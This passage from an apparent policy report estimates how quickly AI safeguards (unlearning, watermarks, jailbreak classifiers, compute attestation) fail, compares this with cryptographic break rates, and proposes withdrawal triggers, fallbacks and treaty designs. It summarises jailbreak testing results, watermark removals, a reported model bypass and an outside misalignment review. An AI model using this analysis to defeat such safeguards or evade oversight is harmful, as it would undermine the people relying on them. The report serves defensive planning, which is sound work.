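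The hazard rate falls early on. Of the 69 submissions to NIST's post-quantum competition, 21 broke in about the first 13 months, a hazard of about 33% a year. Of the remaining 48, 12 broke over the next five years or so, about 6% a year.

**AI defences.** Five of the six dated claims about unlearning were refuted after a total of 22 months, and the sixth, data filtering, has survived for 16. The monthly rate of refutation is therefore h = 5/38, or 13%, with a range of 4% to 31%. The chance of a refutation within a year is 1 − exp(−1.58) = 79%, with a range of 40% to 97%. Three other defences with clear dates were also broken: the KGW watermark after 10 months, proof-of-learning after 5 and pseudorandom codes after 22. Including them gives 8 breaks in 75 months and a 72% chance of refutation within a year.

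On these numbers, the hazard of an unlearning claim is about 70 times that of a famous cryptographic assumption, but only five times that of a new NIST submission in its first year. Much of the apparent gap between AI safeguards and cryptography comes from comparing new designs with old ones.

A single best value of h makes a forecast look more certain than it is. Gupta and Rana use a better method for lattice cryptography, which averages the survival chance over all the plausible values of h. With d breaks in a total exposure E, the chance of surviving a further time s works out as

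(E / (E + s))^d

The main lattice attack improved four times in eight years, then not at all for nine. With d = 4 improvements over E = 17 years, the chance of no improvement in the next five years is (17/22)⁴ = 36%. The paper calls the starting assumption illustrative. The formula sensibly lets quiet years lower the forecast chance of an improvement, but only gradually. For unlearning, it gives 75% within a year instead of 79%.

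### Counting effort instead of years

The public factoring record did not change from February 2020 until September 2026. Then three large RSA numbers were factored in about ten weeks. Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260, and in *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) reports factoring that number with Claude on 19 September. Lu factored RSA-270 in November. *Is RSA broken?* attributes these results to faster engineering on graphics chips, with no new mathematics. The six years without a new record were therefore evidence of how little people had tried rather than of how hard the numbers were to factor.

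The remedy is to measure how long a safeguard survives by attackers' effort instead of by time. If λ is the number of breaks per unit of effort, the chance of surviving effort e is exp(−λe). In tests of Anthropic's newest classifier system, skilled attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries, so λ is about 5 per million queries. At that rate, attackers would have about a 10% chance of finding another in a further 20,000 queries.

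Now let the attackers do ten times as much. The exponent grows tenfold, so the survival chance S becomes S¹⁰:

| Safeguard and period | Chance of a break at the usual effort | At ten times the effort | At ten times the effort, with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed cryptographic scheme, 5 years | 11% | 68% | 30% |
| Unlearning claim, 1 month | 12% | 73% | 34% |
| Newest classifier system, 20,000 queries | 10% | 64% | 27% |

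The last column assumes that hazard grows only with the square root of effort, because ten teams will partly repeat each other's work. Nobody knows the right exponent, and copies of one AI model may repeat each other's work more than human teams do.

Hours of testing also differ in quality. Testers of Anthropic's classifiers found one clear universal jailbreak in about 10,100 hours across three versions. At that rate, seven hours of work would have less than a 0.1% chance of success, yet the UK AI Security Institute's experts broke a leading system in a little over seven hours. The system and the standard for success may have been different, but no plausible difference of that kind explains a factor of a thousand. People can therefore learn little from a developer's report of "thousands of hours" of testing unless they know who did the testing.

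### What the counts leave out

Researchers attack the defences they expect to break, because a successful attack makes a better paper. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing defences against altered images soon prove to be wrong. That may be true of the papers people examined, but it is weaker evidence about the rest.

Counting the ignored defences as survivors creates the opposite problem. Suppose another 20 unlearning claims had each stood for a year because nobody attacked them. Including them would cut the estimated chance of refutation within a year from 79% to 19%, without any evidence that the defences were stronger. A fair count includes only time under serious attack, which is hard to establish even for cryptography.

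Secret breaks make schemes look stronger than they are. Lenstra and Verheul repeat a story about Michael Wiener, who presented a design for a $1 million DES-breaking machine at a conference. Somebody congratulated him and offered him a similar, five-year-old machine for 15% less. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the US government have, as the companies say, always existed in the mathematics. Schemes containing them were therefore weak even in the years when they were recorded as unbroken.

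Secret breaks would have a fairly small effect on the pooled rate. If somebody had secretly made each of the ten breaks five years before publication, h would rise from 2.3% to 2.6% a year. Two more secret breaks among the survivors would make it about 3.1%. Because the pooled rate changes so little, it is also slow to reflect a change in conditions. Three of the twelve survivors are now under some suspicion: elliptic curves, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. CIRG names some versions of the last two as targets of the new quantum algorithm. If all three broke within the next year, the pooled rate would still be only 2.9%, because it would average one year of fast machine effort with 50 years of slow human effort.

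Shared causes are more dangerous, especially for anyone who relies on several safeguards at once. Gupta and Rana consider a common hybrid that protects a connection with both Curve25519 and ML-KEM. They assume a 5% chance that Curve25519 breaks within five years and a 3% chance that ML-KEM does. If the breaks are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.15%. Suppose instead that 2 percentage points of each risk come from one shared cause, such as a new AI model that is very good at algebra. The individual risks stay the same, but the chance of losing both rises to 2%, about 13 times higher. These inputs are only illustrative, but AI research produced bad news about lattices and, apparently, about 256-bit curves within a single week.

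### Forecasts for the four safeguards

The forecasts below are this report's own calculations, made as of 5 December 2026. They cover only safeguards that attackers have not yet beaten, so they leave out Intel's current enclaves and models released after RMU unlearning.

The forecast uses the counts above for unlearning and jailbreak defences, and the records of three hardware designs for attestation. Attackers extracted keys from SGX after about three years and from TDX after slightly less, and nobody has publicly extracted one from an Nvidia GPU in roughly three years of use. That makes two breaks in about nine years across the three designs. Watermarks need a different rule, because time hardly matters once a competent attacker can check the results. Researchers have removed all five watermarks that they seriously tested: KGW, Unigram, EXP, the public version of SynthID-Text and SynthID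 for images. After n successes in n attempts, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next attempt a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 6/7 here.

The ranges account only for sampling error from small samples. The unlearning figure is probably too high for a modest claim that attracts little attention. The attestation figure is probably too low for a treaty, since a government that extracted a key would have strong reason to keep it secret.

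| Safeguard | Event and condition | Chance (95% range) | With ten times the effort | Observation that would revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | A published test removes the mark from most of Claude's text without obvious loss of quality, if a public detector opens and a competent team tries | 86% (48% to 100%) | About the same | One competent adaptive attack fails: 75% for the next |
| Unlearning | Someone refutes the robustness claim for BECON, the newest method, by December 2027, if it attracts as much attention as earlier claims | 75% (40% to 97%) | Over 99% | BECON and data filtering both survive the year: 59% for the next claim over the following year |
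| Compute attestation | Someone publishes the extraction of an attestation key from an Nvidia data-centre GPU by December 2029, if attackers can open the hardware | 44% (8% to 91%) | 95% | Three more years without one: 36% for the three after that. A practical break of P-256 would let attackers forge Intel's reports without touching a chip |
| Jailbreak defence | Skilled attackers find another high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's newest tested classifier system within a million queries, if the system stays unchanged | 83% (12% to over 99%) | 98% | A million such queries find nothing: 45% for the next million |

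## Planning for the failure of safeguards

The forecasts for watermarks, unlearning and jailbreak defences all give a 75% or higher chance of failure, each under its own conditions. Anyone who relies on these safeguards needs to decide in advance what to do when one fails. Cryptographers have spent decades planning for failures whose timing they couldn't predict, and much of their method also works for AI, though usually with less time to act.

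### Mosca's inequality

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems holding long-term secrets must move to quantum-resistant encryption earlier than others. The rule that bears his name, which Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?* sets out, makes this precise. An organisation is already too late if

X + Y > Z

where X is how long its data must stay secure, Y is how long it needs to replace its encryption, and Z is the time until someone can break the old encryption.

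For example, a hospital might have to keep patient records secret for 25 years (X) and need seven years to migrate (Y). If a quantum computer that can break its encryption arrives in 2040, 14 years from now (Z), the hospital is far too late, because X + Y is 32. A record it encrypts in 2033, just before the migration ends, has to stay secret until 2058, but anyone who copied it could read it from 2040. To avoid this entirely, the hospital would have had to finish migrating by 2015. Starting now still reduces the number of new records at risk, but re-encrypting the archive doesn't protect copies that someone has already stolen.

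Nobody knows Z, so a planner also has to choose how much risk to accept. In April 2015 Mosca estimated a one-in-seven chance that quantum computers would break some fundamental public-key scheme by 2026, and a one-in-two chance by 2031. At the time, an organisation that needed ten years to migrate and would accept the one-in-seven risk could promise only one year of secrecy. If it would accept the one-in-two risk, it could promise six.

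Where the only guide is a past failure rate, the rule gives a time limit. If breaks arrive at a constant rate h and the planner accepts a chance p of failure, X + Y can be at most

−ln(1 − p) / h

With p at 10%, the limit is about 4.6 years for a scheme in the GAUGE chronology, a little under six months for attestation keys, and 24 days for an unlearning claim. All three rates are estimated from few breaks, but the differences between them are too large to be explained by small samples.

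For an open-weight model, Y does not apply because no replacement is possible, so the developer is too late if X alone exceeds Z. X is the time the removed knowledge stays dangerous, which might be ten years. A developer could argue for a much smaller X, since newer models may soon make the safeguard irrelevant. But even if X is only six months, an unlearning claim is slightly more likely than not to fail first, at the past rate of refutation. Data filtering has lasted longer, at 16 months, but that is still far short of ten years.

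A developer that hosts its own model needs the filter only while it serves the model, so it has to have a replacement ready by the time the filter breaks. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* makes a similar point about encryption. People can patch a software bug once they find it, but they can't quickly fix a broken cryptographic foundation unless a replacement is already in place. A filter is much easier to replace than a cipher, but having a spare still shortens the repair.

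### Scheduled withdrawal

NIST sorts algorithms into acceptable, deprecated and disallowed, and announces years ahead when an algorithm will move from one category to the next. Setting a date changes who has to make the case, from the people who want to remove the old algorithm to those who want an exception to keep it. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that NIST has projected since 2005 that users would need at least 128 bits of security by 2031. When the post-quantum migration became urgent, NIST changed the plan so that users of 112-bit public-key schemes could go straight to post-quantum ones and avoid migrating twice.

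AI safeguards have no equivalent list. The table gives one possible set of triggers.

| Status | Watermark | Jailbreak filter |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Testers who know the design can't remove or forge it without obvious loss of quality | Experts find no universal jailbreak within an agreed number of hours and queries |
| Deprecated | Someone publishes a removal method that works on most samples | Experts find one; the developer limits high-risk subjects to verified users during the repair |
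| Disallowed | Someone forges it cheaply; courts and schools stop accepting it as proof | A universal jailbreak is public or costs less than a set sum; the model stops answering on those subjects |

Under these rules, every watermark that researchers have seriously tested would be at least deprecated, and KGW would be disallowed as proof, though developers could still leave it on. Finding a watermark that people can remove but not forge is still good evidence that a model wrote the text, while its absence means little. Once people can forge the watermark, finding it proves nothing about who wrote the text. NIST used similar reasoning when it made exceptions for SHA-1.

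The price of an attack makes a good trigger because it is hard to dispute, as the 2015 estimate for SHA-1 collisions showed. With a minimum of $10,000 per universal jailbreak, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have failed in FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed. But those tests left out cheap adaptive attacks such as AISI's, so the rule would have to specify which attacks count.

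Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026 without agreed triggers for withdrawal. The suspension came three days after the public launch, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models*. People close to the matter told The Irish Times that agencies within the same department had tested the model and approved its launch only days earlier (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026). If there had been published criteria, the two sides could at least have argued about whether the reported bypass met them.

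Triggers based on evidence never fire if the attacker keeps the break secret, so approvals should also expire. A filter's test result could lapse after six months, or whenever the developer changes the model, unless testers repeat the test. Expiry would remove some safeguards that still work, but it is the only one of these rules that addresses secret breaks.

### Agility, and laws that name a result

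Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system around it. Barker and colleagues explain that most early designers expected an algorithm to last as long as the product that used it. Their definition of agility for communication protocols covers both adding new algorithms and preventing the use of vulnerable ones. The record of SHA-1 suggests that preventing the use of vulnerable algorithms is harder.

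Separate classifiers are already agile. A watermark detector could check for several marks at once, letting a developer introduce a new mark before dropping the old one. But text already in circulation would keep the old mark, so the developer would have to keep checking for it. After a forgery attack, the developer should trust the old mark only in text that can be shown to predate the attack.

Attestation is the hardest safeguard to change, because nobody can change a key burned into a chip. Barker and colleagues describe the same problem with devices that have a fixed RSA key size, which owners must replace when the minimum size rises. They conclude that it is generally cheaper to design for the change from the start. Otto reports that in its December advisory the NSA stressed being able to replace cryptography as much as its strength, because systems bought today may rely on the same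 cryptography for years.

A fallback makes agility much more useful, because it gives the developer a model to run during the repair. Fable 5's fallback was Claude Opus 4.8, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Anthropic changed course within days after criticism for quietly downgrading some requests. A fallback should be visible to users, because they can't judge how far to trust an answer if they don't know that a weaker model wrote it.

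A law can have the same agility if it requires a result instead of a technique. The EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI output so that machines can detect its origin, and the marking must be effective, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The Act doesn't prescribe a particular watermark, so nobody has to amend it when one fails. But a provider can keep a broken watermark and claim that nothing better is feasible. To address this, legislators could borrow from NIST's method by stating the result in law and letting a technical body keep a dated list of the techniques that currently achieve it.

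### Layers that fail together

Suppose a filter has a 20% chance of failing in a given year, and so does the account monitoring behind it.

Now suppose that some shared cause, such as a new attack or a configuration mistake, defeats every layer with probability c. When it doesn't occur, each layer fails on its own with probability r. A single layer then fails with probability c + (1 − c)r, and n layers all fail with probability

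c + (1 − c)rⁿ

Keeping each layer's total risk at 20% gives these results:

| Chance of a shared cause | Two layers fail | Three layers fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 10.1% |

If the layers have no shared cause of failure, the third layer cuts the risk by four-fifths. If there is a 10% chance that a single cause defeats all of them, the third layer lowers the risk by only one percentage point, and the developer would do better to look for what the layers have in common.

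Anthropic found that one setting in its own systems had disabled two layers of safeguards, its filters and its human review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, which some 50,000 people used. According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the setting also disabled the record of what the filters would have flagged, so nothing reached the human reviewers. Anthropic later had another model search the transcripts it had kept. Excluding the company's own test attacks, the model flagged 62, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

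Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Signed metadata and an invisible watermark work well together because a screenshot strips the metadata but should leave the watermark, and someone who learns to forge the watermark still can't forge the signature. Two classifiers trained on the same machine-written examples are a worse pair, since text altered to evade one will often evade the other.

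### What current rules require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. The table compares these laws with the EU's marking duty and what Anthropic does voluntarily.

| Rule or practice | Re-testing | Incident reports | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
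| EU AI Act marking duty | Not specified | None for a broken mark | None |
| EU code of practice on marking (first draft, December 2025) | Before release and afterwards | None for a broken mark | Several kinds of mark at once |
| SB 53 | Yearly review of the framework, not of each safeguard | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None; the framework must describe how the developer responds to incidents |
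| RAISE Act | Much as in SB 53 | Within 72 hours | Much as in SB 53 |
| Anthropic's own practice | Regular risk reports, some with outside review | Some incidents, in its risk reports | An older model takes over high-risk requests |

SB 53's list of critical incidents includes deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, and a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls. The list doesn't include a universal jailbreak that a researcher finds before anyone uses it. The eleven months without filters probably wouldn't qualify, since nobody found any resulting harm. Cryptographers learned of most failures from published attacks that had hurt no one, and the incident rules don't require developers to report the equivalent attacks on AI safeguards.

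Company frameworks could fill the gap, but companies can rewrite them. In cryptographic terms, the companies set their own withdrawal dates and can move them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who objects that the third version of Anthropic's framework dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't show that risks are under control. He adds that a second, weaker framework for legal compliance has no binding rules on the company's internal use of its models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends both changes as necessary flexibility. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 likewise lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

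### METR's review and Anthropic's release pause

Outside review is a partial answer to that problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend, in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

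If a model is considered safe because it can't do much damage, that conclusion no longer holds when a more capable model arrives, whatever happens to the safeguards. The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

METR had more access for its next assessment, which concerned AI systems that speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid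 helping competitors. A threshold is a poor trigger if informed people can't agree whether a model has crossed it and outsiders can't see why they disagree.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause resembles NIST's early ban on SHA-1 for new federal signatures, because Anthropic judged a safeguard too weak and acted without waiting for an attacker to prove it.

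News coverage partly confused this pause with a separate delay. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage on the next model's training, which Anthropic moved from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the essay but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China.

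A pause by one company also does little to prevent misuse if an attacker can turn to another company's model, so the same standard has to bind every company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the companies. According to CyberScoop, Amodei also suggests that a federal centre for AI standards could get the power to decide when a pause is warranted. The centre's role would be the closest equivalent to NIST's in cryptography, but with more authority, since NIST's rules bind only federal agencies.

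### Objections to planning for failure

One objection to early withdrawal is that it removes protection that still works. Withdrawing every scheme at its first published weakness would have meant abandoning AES unnecessarily.

The case for replacing a safeguard early is stronger when its failure rate is higher. Suppose that replacing it a year early costs C, and that being caught with a broken one costs L. Early replacement is worthwhile if the chance of failure in that year, multiplied by L, is more than C. For a scheme in the GAUGE chronology, the yearly chance is about 2.3%, so L must be more than about 44 times C. For an unlearning claim, which has a 79% chance of refutation within a year, L need only be about 1.3 times C. Caution about early withdrawal is therefore reasonable for established ciphers but much less so for new AI safeguards. This calculation assumes that a better replacement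 is available. No text watermark is clearly better than the ones researchers have beaten, so it is sensible to keep the existing watermark and rely on it less.

A rushed migration costs more than a planned one and can take important systems down. Soghoian fears that the alarm of December 2026 will lead to an upgrade as large as the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. New algorithms may also strain equipment designed for the old ones. Barker and colleagues give the size of an ML-DSA signature as 2,420 bytes, about six times that of an RSA signature of similar strength.

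A hurried repair to an AI filter more often harms its honest users. During the Fable 5 suspension, Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* that nobody can separate offensive from defensive programming finely enough to close the reported bypass. He concluded that Anthropic could either stop trying to block such requests or remove much of the model's coding ability. The repaired classifier showed that this was too pessimistic, although it still blocks some of honest users' harmless work.

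These problems are a reason to prepare early. An organisation that knows where it uses each algorithm, and has practised replacing one, can switch quickly and break less. The same is true of a developer that has tested a stricter filter on ordinary traffic before needing it.

The last objection is that imperfect safeguards still stop most misuse, and there is evidence for this. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The company reported other cases involving cyberattacks and surveillance between December 2025 and August 2026. Its figures can't show how many attempts succeeded unnoticed, but a filter that takes weeks of work to beat still stops people who don't try that hard.

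How much a broken filter still helps depends on who does the damage. A filter that stops the 990 least skilled of 1,000 attempts at misuse prevents 99% of the harm if every attempt would do equal harm. It prevents only 9% if each of the ten skilled attackers would do 1,000 times as much harm as an amateur. The first case is closer to routine fraud and the second to weapons of mass destruction. A developer can reasonably keep a broken filter running against fraud while telling regulators that it no longer counts as protection against a well-resourced group.

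### Commitments that nobody can undo

All these tools assume that someone can act after a safeguard fails. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that option, so it should ask whether the model would be acceptable with its safeguards removed. If not, the release depends on the safeguard lasting as long as the danger does, and no unlearning method has yet been shown to come close to that.

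Releasing a model in stages postpones the decision about whether to release the full version. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 and published progressively larger versions over nine months. The Decoder reports that OpenAI released the full model after the feared harms had not appeared, and probably in part because alternatives already existed. The method works if the smaller versions reveal the problems of the largest, but a dangerous ability may appear only in the largest.

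A developer could also delay publishing a finished model while outside testers attack it under contract. If breaks came at the past rate for unlearning claims, six months of testing would uncover one before release a little over half the time, and two weeks would do so only about 6% of the time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted an experimental two-week waiting period for a different purpose, before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. A six-month delay would put the developer at a disadvantage in a competitive market, but finding a break after release would be too late to change the outcome.

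A treaty that relies on compute attestation is harder to revise than a company policy, because governments may give up other ways of checking on each other once they have it. The method behind the attestation forecast gives a hardware design about a 22% chance of lasting ten years without someone publicly extracting its keys. The true chance is probably lower under a treaty.

Negotiators can still plan for attestation to fail when they write the agreement. They could limit how long attestations from each generation of chips count as evidence, whether or not anyone has published an attack, and require new chips to carry a post-quantum identity key from the factory. They could also keep trained inspectors visiting from the first year, because a country that already admits inspectors will find it harder to refuse them when attestation fails.
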